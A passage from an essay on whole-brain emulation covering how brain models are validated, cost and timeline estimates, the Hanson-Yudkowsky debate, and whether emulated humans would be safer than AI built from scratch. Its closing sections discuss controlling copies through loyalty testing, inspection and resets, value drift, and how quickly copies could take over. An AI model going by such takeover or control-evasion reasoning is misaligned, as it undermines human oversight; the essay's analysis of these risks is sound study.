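Detailed simulations can mislead in another way, because cortex-like activity is fairly easy to produce. In 2000 Nicolas Brunel showed that a network of identical integrate-and-fire neurons with random connections will fire irregularly, much as cortex does, if inhibition is strong enough. Irregular spikes in a simulation are therefore weak evidence that its wiring is right. Similarly, in the lobster circuits of Prinz and colleagues, very different values for ion channels and synapses gave nearly identical rhythms, so a matching rhythm is weak evidence that those values are right.

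Matching measurements is better evidence, but only if the modellers did not use those measurements to build the model. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. The team adjusted the model's connections until the firing in each layer matched recordings from mice, so the match in firing rates was expected. The model also led to predictions about how the cortex is wired, and independent experiments confirmed some of them.

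In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with another measurement, the pattern of currents flowing into and out of neurons at each depth of the cortex. The model didn't reproduce this pattern, even though its firing rates had looked right. They improved it by changing some connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. The second measurement revealed that the first match was partly due to wrong values in the model.

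### What neuroscientists' methods find in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists judge models of the brain by the same statistics they use to study the brain. If those statistics don't capture how a system works, a model can match them and still be wrong. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely and that has 3,510 transistors in the version they studied. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wires and built a simulation that could run old video games.

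Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games.

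A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of these are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The chip's transistors carry out general operations such as adding numbers, which one game may use and another may not. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to features of an image. This revealed almost nothing about what those transistors were for. The methods revealed many patterns but not the chip's basic organisation.

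A method that misses the structure of a simple, fully recorded microprocessor needs other evidence in its favour before anyone relies on it for a brain. It may still work better on tissue than on a chip, because brains are not microprocessors.

The study is more encouraging about emulating a brain than about understanding one. The enthusiasts built their copy by tracing wires, without modelling any game, and it ran the games. Hanson hopes to copy a brain in the same way. However, the enthusiasts already knew what a transistor does, and they could check their copy by seeing whether *Donkey Kong* appeared.

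### Five tests of a faithful copy

Brain modellers need checks that are equally hard to pass by accident. The following tests become roughly more demanding from top to bottom.

| Test | What the testers do | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out recordings | Compare the copy with neural activity that nobody used to build it | The model only fits its own training data |
| New interventions | Silence neurons or give a drug, in ways not used in fitting | The right activity comes from the wrong mechanism |
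| Long runs | Leave the copy running for days of simulated time | Small errors build up until activity dies out or runs wild |
| Learning | Teach the copy and the animal the same new task | The copy is a frozen snapshot |
| Individual memories and habits | Check for things that only the scanned animal had learned | The copy is a generic member of its species |

A model's score on held-out recordings should be judged against the best score possible, which is below 1 because a real neuron responds slightly differently each time the same film is shown. This applies Sandberg and Bostrom's noise standard. Suppose a neuron's responses to two showings have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even a perfect model of the neuron's average response could then reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the response to a single showing. A model that scores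 0.6 has therefore achieved 85 per cent of what is possible.

Long runs can expose errors that are too small to notice in short ones. For example, each spike in a simulated network might cause, on average, 1.01 further spikes about five milliseconds later, when the right number is just under 1. After ten rounds, or a twentieth of a second, activity would have risen by only 10 per cent. After a thousand rounds, or five seconds, it would be about 21,000 times too high if neurons could fire without limit. They would instead reach their maximum firing rate long before then, which in an animal would look like a seizure. A long run therefore also tests whether the copy includes the brain's own mechanisms for correcting such errors.

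Researchers could run the last test on mice. They could train ten mice to lick a spout when they hear a tone, tossing a coin for each mouse to decide whether its tone is high or low. Another team, not told the results of the tosses, would then scan the brains, build the copies and play both tones to each copy. Copies of a generic mouse brain would respond to the correct tone in about five of the ten cases. The chance of getting all ten right by luck is 1 in 1,024.

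Zanichelli and colleagues instead list what a model must contain to count as a "minimal brain emulation". Their requirements include a complete and accurate connectome, neurons with several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that can grow and disappear. Shiu and colleagues' fly model would not qualify, because it treats each neuron as a single point. The list helps identify what a model lacks, but Zanichelli and colleagues are clear that meeting it would not prove the model accurate. They also consider it an open question which biological details matter, so it would be odd to reject a simpler model that passed all five tests because its neurons had too few compartments.

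The table gives a rough judgement of how far each model has got.

| Model | Best result so far |
|---|---|
| IBM's cat-scale model (2009) | None of the five tests; it demonstrated computing capacity |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex (2015 and 2024) | Partial success on held-out recordings and interventions |
| Allen Institute's visual cortex model (2020) | Some correct predictions about wiring; failed a new measurement and needed correcting |
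| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | None yet; it demonstrated computing capacity at high detail |
| CerebroSim (2026) | None; an apparent mismatch with brain scans |
| Digital twin of mouse visual cortex (2025) | Strong on held-out recordings, even for new kinds of image; cannot represent changes to the wiring |
| Minimal cell JCVI-syn3A (2026) | Matches measurements of the ordinary cell cycle, though the team knew many of them in advance |
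| Worm model based on wiring (2023) | Poor at predicting the size of responses when experimenters stimulate single neurons |
| Fly brain model (2024) | Good at predicting the effects of new interventions on feeding and grooming |

None of these brain models has passed the tests of learning a new task as the animal does or retaining what one individual had learned. Even the easier tests are hard to carry out in full for mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, a little over 1 per cent of the brain's neurons, and sample them only twice a second, which is too slow to separate individual spikes. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells much more than a millimetre below the surface. A team with a perfect copy of a mouse brain would have no recordings to compare with most of the copy's neurons,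 and would have to rely heavily on whether the copy behaved like the mouse.

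## What would emulating a human brain take, and when could it be done?

A human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain and more than 1,200 times as many neurons. To emulate one, a team would have to preserve and slice the tissue, image it, trace the wiring, label important molecules, learn from living neurons how each type of cell behaves, and then run the model. The records in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that accompanies their report. The gaps in the table were calculated using simple arithmetic.

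| Step | Best so far | Needed for a human brain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice and image | About 1 cubic millimetre of human cortex | 1.2 million cubic millimetres | 1.2 million times |
| Trace and proofread | 104 human neurons; about 140,000 in a fly | 86 billion neurons | 600,000 times the fly |
| Label molecules | No labelled connectome of any animal | An unknown number of molecules, throughout the brain | Unknown |
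| Record living neurons | About a million mouse neurons, twice a second | Ideally 86 billion, 200 times a second | 8.6 million times |
| Run the model | 86 billion simple neurons, 120 times slower than life | Realistic neurons and synapses, at normal speed | 120 times, before adding any detail |

### Slicing and imaging

A cubic millimetre of tissue yields about 33,000 slices if each is 30 nanometres thick. A whole human brain, cut into blocks of that size and sliced the same way, would yield 40 billion slices. At this scale, very small error rates matter. Schons gives the example of tracing software that goes wrong in one image out of 100,000. It would follow a nerve fibre correctly for a millimetre 72 per cent of the time. Over 10 centimetres, which some human fibres exceed, it would make about 33 mistakes.

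Imaging is slow too. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimating that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than the volume assumed for the mouse, so imaging one at the same rate would take 240,000 microscope-years, or 24 years with 10,000 microscopes.

The images would also need enormous storage space. If each point in the image is 10 nanometres wide and takes two bytes, images of a whole human brain would fill 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Schons puts humanity's total storage capacity in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report compression methods that shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would leave about 19 million terabytes. The finished wiring map needs only 1,000 to 10,000 terabytes, so a team that trusted its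 tracing could delete most of the images afterward.

Expansion microscopy may make imaging cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells and spreads the tissue's parts until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish structures that previously required an electron microscope. But the expanded tissue still has to be imaged, and Schons calculates that a human brain expanded to 24 times its original width would occupy 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

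### Proofreading the wiring

People have to correct the tracing software whenever it splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole brain would take

3.5 hours × 86 billion neurons ≈ 300 billion hours

This is a year's full-time work for 150 million people. At $50 an hour it would cost $15 trillion.

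The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The sample is so small that it cuts off most of the longer fibres, and Schons reports that a single complex mouse neuron can easily take 40 hours. On the other hand, nearly 70 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few short dendrites.

In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing tool that includes a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how closely the result resembles a real neuron. Schons calculates that a proofreader using it could get through 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, 84 times the 800 implied by the Wellcome Trust's estimate.

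An 84-fold improvement would reduce the 300 billion hours to 3.6 billion, while an estimate based on the brain's volume gives 18 billion. Either would still take people millions of years of work. Schons estimates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would mean spending about one cent per neuron in total, compared with about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $50 an hour, a cent pays for less than a second of a person's time, so almost all of the work would have to be automated.

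The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart instead. It gives each neuron a random combination of about 20 proteins as a barcode. If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell. Twenty proteins that can each be present or absent allow about a million combinations, so about 80,000 neurons in a human brain would share each barcode. The barcodes are enough to match nearby fragments but not to identify a neuron on their own. The greater difficulty is that researchers have to genetically alter the neurons to produce the proteins. They can do this in mice, but doing it throughout a living person's brain would be much harder.

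Schons expects automation to solve most of the proofreading problem within several years. He thinks the first human wiring map would then cost about $100 billion at current microscope and storage prices, and that later maps would cost tens of billions each because they could reuse the equipment.

### Labelling the molecules

Electron microscopy shows little about molecules, but technicians can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins in expanded tissue. A microscope can usually distinguish only about four to six labels at once, so if the model needed data on 100 proteins, the team would need to stain and image the tissue around 20 times.

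Nobody knows how many proteins to label. Schons thinks hundreds of molecular labels might be needed. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had omitted an essential protein might have to start again with another person's brain. This is a strong reason to test the whole procedure first on mice, and probably on other animals.

### Learning the rules from living neurons

Recordings from living human brains usually cover a few hundred neurons at a time and come from electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The methods that record a million neurons in a mouse depend on genetically engineered sensors, which researchers can't ethically put throughout a person's brain.

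Schons estimates that the amount of data researchers can record per second has grown about 1,000-fold in 40 years. At that rate, closing the 8.6-million-fold gap in the table would take another 92 years. That growth may not continue, because light scatters in tissue and electrodes damage it. Schons thinks that recording every neuron in a human brain is centuries away, if it is possible at all.

He therefore hopes that researchers can learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They would record small pieces of living brain, map the same pieces after the animal's death, and train a neural network to predict the recordings from the maps. The network could then estimate the behaviour of neurons that nobody had recorded. Some evidence suggests that this could work. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength, but synaptic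 strength is only one of many properties the network would have to predict.

Schons suggests recording two cubic millimetres in each animal. One would always come from the same small set of regions, so that researchers could compare animals, and the other would come from a different region each time, so that the recordings gradually covered the whole brain. He estimates that a feasibility study would cost $50 million to $100 million. But he can't say whether a working system would need a hundred or ten thousand hours of recordings from a cubic millimetre, and he accepts that the idea might fail entirely.

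The rules for learning are harder still to measure. Ideally, researchers would watch individual synapses change over days throughout a brain. Microscopes that resolve every synapse in a large volume work only on dead tissue, so they show each synapse at only one moment. Researchers can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and examine different ones at different times, but these neurons may not learn as they would in a brain.

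Inferring a human neuron's behavior from its structure alone seems to me the weakest part of the plan, because nobody has shown that it can be done. More microscopes and better software would solve most of the problems with the wiring map.

### Running the model

In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, as Schons describes. The team leader, Jianfeng Feng, used an MRI scan of his own brain to guide the connections. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, mainly because the GPUs had to wait for signals from one another. The model represented each neuron as a single point with about 600 synapses on average, fewer than in a real brain.

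A 2026 estimate puts the requirement for a more realistic model at 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. Its author made many of the calculations with the help of an AI model, which also wrote most of the appendices, so they need checking. The main step is simple. The author assumed 170 trillion synapses, more than the 100 trillion used in earlier sections, and 16 bytes of memory for each:

170 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 2.7 million gigabytes

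An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 34,000 of them just to store the synapses. Simulating learning in the synapses would roughly double the memory required, but storing some of the numbers less precisely would offset part of the increase, bringing the total to about 40,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $80,000 an hour.

Reaching the lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 chips ($40,000 and $20,000 an hour) would require deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works without them, and deleting them would be risky if the aim were to preserve someone's memories.

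All these figures also depend on an efficient program. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take about 200,000 chips for the calculations alone, and far more to move the data in and out of memory. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second on average, so a synapse is idle most of the time. An event-driven program calculates a synapse's state only when a spike arrives, and the number of chips needed then depends on memory. Researchers have measured the benefits of this method on single GPUs, but not on tens of thousands working together.

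The most important assumption is the level of detail. The 2026 estimate divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley-style ion channels, which is close to level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. It leaves out gene activity, glia and neuromodulators. Five compartments may also be too few. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network with 9.2 million parameters to reproduce a model of one rat neuron with millisecond precision. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex needed a network like that, the emulation would require about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations a second, about 500 times the central estimate from 2026.

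Still, the lack of data for an emulation is a bigger obstacle at this level than computing power. Twenty thousand chips is about one eight-hundredth of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated was running at the end of 2025, so enough chips already exist even if an emulation needed ten times as many. Simulating the brain's molecules, by contrast, would take billions of times more than all of that capacity.

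### When could it happen?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned his guesses about each obstacle into a range of dates. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. In each of 100,000 scenarios, Sandberg's model drew:

- a level of detail, usually close to detailed electrophysiology;
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
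- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data;
- a starting date for serious research, within 30 years;
- the time needed to develop scanning, typically about ten years;
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, which varied much more widely.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

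For example, if research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience 25, and computers become cheap enough in 2048, then emulation arrives in 2055. Speeding up scanning by a decade would make no difference in this scenario.

The median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. These dates exclude the fifth of scenarios in which computers never became good enough, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 was about 40 per cent. Sandberg also assumed that a scan can be turned into a working model. If there is a serious chance that it can't, the overall probability should be lower.

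The results also depend heavily on how computing is assumed to improve. Using an older set of data moved the median to 2059, and using a simple exponential curve moved it to 2115. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because the inputs were largely his own guesses.

Some of those guesses now look out of date. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of his scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. At roughly $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s would cost $600 million, which is within the model's largest budgets but well above its typical one. If level 5 is detailed enough, hardware is therefore less of a problem than Sandberg expected, and the date depends mainly on scanning and neuroscience. His model is least informative about these because there were no past trends in either to fit it to.

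Schons bases his forecast on talks with experts and on trends in technology. If researchers first emulate the brain of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic, and his more cautious version adds 20 to 50 years for humans, which extends the range to the late 2090s. Even the cautious dates depend on the earlier steps succeeding, and the budget depends on scanning becoming much cheaper.

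It also assumes a large increase in effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. If nobody funds the work on the mouse brain, human brain emulation will be delayed however well the technology works.

Sandberg's forecast was for a one-to-one model of a scanned human brain, whereas Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Sandberg and Bostrom called the more demanding goal of reproducing a particular mind "person emulation". Schons's late-2040s date is not a forecast of that, so someone hoping to be uploaded should expect to wait longer.

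How much longer it would take to copy a particular person depends on how much the rules for each type of neuron vary between people. If the rules are nearly the same in everyone, a team could learn them from many brains and apply them to one person's wiring, so copying that person would mainly require another scan. If the rules differ because of people's genes or experiences, the team would need to measure much more about that person.

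### Could advanced AI shorten the work?

AI has already sped up proofreading, and it could probably help with other steps that depend mostly on analysis, such as compressing images, fitting parameters, writing faster simulation software and choosing which experiments to run. But faster analysis won't make a gel set or a neuron mature any sooner. Schons therefore doubts that large gains on some steps will speed up the whole process equally, since it has dozens of interdependent steps.

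For example, suppose a project needs 15 years of analysis followed by 10 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the project takes about ten years and two months instead of 25 years. Making the analysis 1,000 times faster would save less than another two months. Proofreading is approaching a similar limit. Schons estimates that it would keep pace with imaging if it became 500 times faster than in the Wellcome Trust's plan. Beyond that point, faster proofreading would not finish the work sooner unless imaging also sped up.

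But less laboratory work might be needed. An AI system that chose experiments well might learn the same rules from far fewer recordings. It might also design faster microscopes, or learn to predict behaviour from structure so reliably that researchers could skip most recordings in large brains. Better molecular simulations might replace some experiments on learning, though they currently cost far more than the experiments.

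The 2026 hardware estimate also includes a timeline for a superintelligent AI doing the work if it existed now: about six months if everything succeeded at the first attempt and someone spent around $10 billion, and more realistically over a year. Scanning the brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, or robots to replace them. These figures assume that engineers can combine today's best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes, which nobody has done at the necessary resolution. With the equipment used in the best demonstration so far, the scan would take 900,000 microscope-years.

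This does not contradict Schons's forecast, because he did not assume superintelligent AI. In both forecasts, laboratory work sets the minimum time, but they differ on how far money and machines can shorten it. A team with enough microscopes can image a million blocks of tissue at once, but it can't speed up steps that must happen in sequence this way. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before they can be used in an experiment, and preparing tissue for a scan takes several weeks.

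I think one or two years is too short, even with very capable AI, to develop an emulation that has to work for years. Researchers would have to test whether a copied mouse still learns and behaves normally after months of simulated life. They could run the copy faster than real time, but they would still have to wait for the living mice they compared it with. If the copy went wrong, they might need to label different molecules, scan another brain and start the comparison again.

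## Is copying the brain easier or safer than building AI from scratch?

Even on hopeful forecasts, a human brain emulation is decades away and would cost tens of billions of dollars. Hanson thought building AI from scratch was probably harder still, because he expected engineers to find a working model of a brain cell before they found algorithms for everything a brain does. Other people favour emulation because a copied human might be less dangerous than a machine designed or trained from scratch.

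### Hanson's case for starting with cells

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson argues that brain emulation and AI built from scratch both require people to understand something well enough to build a replacement for it. Building AI from scratch means replacing nearly everything useful that a brain does. An emulation has to replace only what a cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out.

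An emulation also needs a scan and fast computers, but Hanson argues that both requirements depend on how complicated the model of each cell must be. If a simple model is good enough, the scan can record less and the computer has less to calculate. The comparison between the two routes therefore depends on whether brains or brain cells need the more complicated model.

Hanson expects cells to turn out simpler than whole brains. Scientists have already modelled some of the cells that handle the first stages of sight and hearing, and what those cells do for the brain looks fairly simple. Whole brains look complicated, and people do a very wide range of tasks. Even if a simple program could do each task, a system that did them all might have to be complicated.

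Hanson knew that expert opinion leaned the other way. AI researchers were excited about their progress, while few neuroscientists publicly expected emulations soon. He gave this little weight, since AI researchers had been similarly excited every decade or two. He thought that people who expected AI built from scratch to come first were in effect claiming that brains are simpler than brain cells.

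### Can a substitute for a brain be simpler than one for its cells?

Hanson's argument assumes that the simplest working substitute for a brain is more complicated than the simplest working substitute for its cells. That assumption could be false. A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, but engineers are looking for substitutes, and Hanson concedes that a substitute for a brain need not contain substitutes for brain cells.

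Machines can do some of the things brains do without containing anything as complicated as a neuron. They can do sums better than any person, for example, and a circuit that adds two 32-digit binary numbers needs only about 160 logic gates (five for each pair of digits). By comparison, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network with 9.2 million parameters to copy a detailed model of one rat neuron.

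Hanson replies that addition is only one task. That reply was strong when engineers had to write a separate program for each task, but training has weakened it. To train a large neural network, engineers choose its layout and a method for adjusting its connections, and the network learns the rest from data. The finished network is extremely complicated, but nobody had to understand that complexity to build it.

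| Route | What people must work out | Where the remaining detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI written by hand | Algorithms for each thing a brain does | Nowhere; people have to supply it all |
| AI trained from scratch | A network layout and a training method | Training data |
| Brain emulation | A rule for each type of cell | The scan of a brain |

Emulation has always benefited from the distinction between what people must work out and what they needn't. A wiring map holds far more detail than anyone could understand, and Hanson doesn't count that detail as something people must work out. By the same standard, the contents of a trained network shouldn't count either. The fair comparison is between a rule for each type of cell and a method for training a network, and the rules for cells aren't obviously simpler. Hanson's premise might still be true if the brain does something important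 that no amount of training can supply.

He also argues that natural selection has had a long time to produce brains that are just as intelligent but simpler and need fewer resources, and it hasn't done so. But it could only produce designs made of living cells that grow from an egg and help the animal at every step. Its failure is weak evidence about machines that don't have to meet those conditions. Natural selection also hardly ever produced wheels. One of Hanson's commenters replied to that comparison that legs had been far more useful than wheels until recently. That is fair, but it suggests only that a good artificial design may need suitable surroundings, as wheels need roads.

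Another commenter, who had worked in a lab that simulated neural networks, said people there thought it was easier to model a network than to model a single neuron in detail, because they could use a simple learning rule for every neuron and ignore most of its chemistry. This supports Hanson's critics only if such a network can do what a brain does, which was much more doubtful then than it is now.

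### Yudkowsky's opposing view

Hanson's best-known opponent on this question is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. They mainly argued about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on how complicated intelligence is.

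In 2011 Yudkowsky argued that building AI from scratch is simpler than it looks. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and he claimed that at least 90 per cent of it was junk, which would leave at most 75 megabytes to describe the whole body, including the brain. He considered the brain less complicated than Windows Vista. He guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He admitted that this was more an impression from reading the literature than something he could prove.

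The argument from DNA supports part of his view. Storing the strengths of a brain's 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 million megabytes, over a million times the 75 megabytes. Biologists disagree about how much DNA is junk, but even the full 750 megabytes would be far too little. DNA therefore can't specify each synapse, and most of the detail must come from growth and learning. This makes it plausible that a fairly short recipe can produce an intelligent system if that system has enough to learn from.

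But the argument doesn't show that brains are easier to replace than brain cells. The same DNA also encodes the cells, with all their ion channels and receptors, so its length sets the same upper limit on the complexity of both.

Hanson replied that the power of a mind lies mostly in what it knows. He compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of the thousands of particular things in it, not because of a clever street plan. If someone built a better-planned city in the desert, few people would move there. He cited the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and spent years on Cyc, a system whose builders gave it large amounts of knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had been given the knowledge and still hadn't begun improving rapidly.

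Neither man's picture matches what happened. Today's language models contain an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected an intelligent machine would have to. But their builders trained them on text instead of entering the knowledge by hand, as Cyc's builders did, or copying it from a brain. In the debate, Hanson said machines had to acquire what is in people's heads somehow, and that emulation was the most likely way. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would absorb human knowledge from the internet, which is closer to how language models are trained. Text is a poor record of any one person, as the earlier diary example showed, but billions of pages by millions of people turned out to contain a great deal of what people know.

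Yudkowsky also doubted that the brain was worth copying. He mentioned the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule. Suppose the cards show 4, 7, A and K, and the rule is that every even number has a vowel on its back. The right choices are 4 and K, since only an even number paired with a consonant would break the rule. Most people choose wrongly, often picking 4 and A. A faithful emulation would make the same mistake, while an engineer building a system from scratch can try to avoid it.

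### Aircraft, birds and half-finished brains

In 2008 Hanson suggested that once an emulation worked, engineers could make it several orders of magnitude cheaper by simplifying it and checking that it stayed sane. Yudkowsky objected, in a comment included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that proposing a "whole-bird emulation" was very different from proposing to make the emulated bird vastly more efficient without understanding how it flies. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so there would be plenty to remove.

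Engineers achieved flight without copying feathers or flapping wings, and people often use this to argue for building AI from scratch. But the Wright brothers did borrow a principle from birds. Wilbur Wright watched how birds twist their wings to keep their balance, and the brothers built a similar mechanism into their aircraft. The equivalent in AI would be a system that is both neuromorphic and de novo. How well the comparison works also depends on the aim. An aeroplane can't replace a particular pet bird for its owner, though it is a good substitute for a bird as a way to cross the Atlantic.

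Brain research might lead to a similar kind of borrowing. Researchers working towards a full emulation will learn many smaller things first, such as how one type of neuron adjusts its synapses or how a small piece of cortex is organised. AI engineers could use those findings long before anyone can emulate a whole brain, so an emulation project could end up producing neuromorphic AI instead.

A toy calculation shows why this order is likely. Suppose an emulation requires ten discoveries about the brain, a useful neuromorphic AI requires any five of them, and each discovery is equally likely to come at any time in the next 40 years. On average, the fifth discovery comes after about 18 years and the tenth after about 36. AI engineers would therefore have about 18 years to use the first five discoveries before the emulation was ready.

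Hanson would dispute the assumption that half of the discoveries are useful. In 2011 he argued that an emulation that is almost right doesn't work at all, while one that is right works as well as a person. If the separate pieces are useless too, AI engineers have nothing to borrow.

A failed copy of a whole brain can still contain a useful part. Lappalainen and colleagues' network detects motion using a fly's wiring, although nobody has a working copy of the fly. Anyone who learns to copy a whole human cortex will first have learned to copy a small piece of it. Critics of emulation research argue that refusing to study how the brain works would not prevent this, because a project would still have to test its methods on small pieces. They also doubt that a project large enough to succeed could keep its methods secret for years.

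The record so far gives the spillover argument little support. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neural networks, but even one forceful critic of emulation research believes that few ideas have passed from brain science to AI, because neuroscience hasn't yet progressed far enough to offer much. The person who made the 2026 hardware estimate roughly guesses that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. If that is anywhere near right, the risk from a modest project is small, though it would be larger for a project with enough money to succeed.

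### Where the race stands in 2026

AI built from scratch is so far well ahead of brain emulation. No emulation of any animal has yet learned a new task as the animal would, while in 2026 networks trained from scratch hold conversations, write software and help with scientific research. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016, and its AlphaFold 2 came close to solving protein structure prediction in 2020. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

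The gap in cost is just as wide. The 2026 estimate's central figure for running one emulated person is 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model at once, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. At 2026 prices, a language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that took three hours to write one would cost $120,000. The emulation would be the better choice only for work that required that particular person.

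These results count against Hanson's claim that emulation was the easier route, at least for the tasks that AI built from scratch can already do. They don't show that emulation is impossible, and it has had far less funding. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, probably about 10,000 times the tens of millions spent directly on brain emulation. The emulation field would look very different if governments had spent as much on scanning brains.

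However, the difference in funding is partly due to how soon each route produces something to sell. A half-finished language model can already answer some questions, so a company can sell it and spend the money on a better one. If Hanson is right about the threshold, a company couldn't sell a half-finished emulation, and investors would have to fund every step before they knew whether the last one would work. AI built from scratch would therefore attract money sooner even if the two routes were equally difficult.

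### Would a copied human be safer?

Emulation could be safer than building AI from scratch even if it isn't easier. Eth argues that values such as fairness or happiness would be very hard to define precisely enough for a machine, but a copy of a decent person would already have them, along with compassion. Neuromorphic AI would have the disadvantages of both other routes, because its brain-like design would make it hard to understand but wouldn't give it human motives. Eth therefore expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more similar to a human brain, with neuromorphic AI near the bottom and a faithful emulation at the top.

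One objection is that human motives are often bad, and that power can corrupt people whose motives were good. An emulated person would also be in a position no one has ever been in, without a body and perhaps with thousands of copies. Eth expects the public to insist that the first people scanned are unusually ethical, but nobody knows how even an ethical person would behave after years in that position.

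A copy might also differ from the original in ways that matter. Eth thinks minor mistakes may be tolerable because the brain is resilient. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak, but the chemistry of learning and mood seems more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a common type of sedative, interfere with forming memories, and antidepressants change how people respond to emotion. A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore talk normally on its first day and slowly become a different person. The 2026 estimate raises the concern that the copy could be, in effect, drunk or insane.

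Supporters answer that people could test a copy before trusting it. Eth notes that psychologists and psychiatrists already know a lot about recognising antisocial people, and nothing comparable exists for an unfamiliar machine. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, pointed out that a government could test copies exhaustively for loyalty, inspect their simulated brains, and regularly restore them from a saved state so that their values didn't drift.

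These tests might work, but engineers can copy, inspect and reset a language model in the same way. The advantage of an emulation is that psychologists know what normal human behaviour looks like. That helps less with slow changes, which may take months to appear, or with abilities that no human has had. If the emulations can suffer, testing one to destruction may also amount to torturing and killing a person. Yudkowsky raised this objection when Hanson described experiments on emulations, and Hanson replied that experiments on a willing volunteer were not obviously wrong.

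Engineers who build AI from scratch can be tempted to release a capable system before they know it is safe. Some supporters of emulation also argue from Hanson's threshold that emulation involves less of a trade-off between capability and safety, because a copy that works at all will have motives close to the original's.

This holds only if the builders copy the brain. They will probably lack many measurements, and may be tempted to fill the gaps by training the model until it performs well. But such training rewards the model for being capable, and many learning rules besides the brain's could make it equally capable. The resulting system might resemble its original for half a minute and then learn in ways that no human does. Despite that resemblance, it would be neuromorphic AI, the kind Eth considers most dangerous.

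### How quickly could copies take over?

Eth also expects emulations to leave people more time to react. Billions of people already have human-level intelligence, and none has taken over the world. The brain's messy design would make an emulation harder to improve than an AI built from scratch, so a dangerous emulation would be easier to stop.

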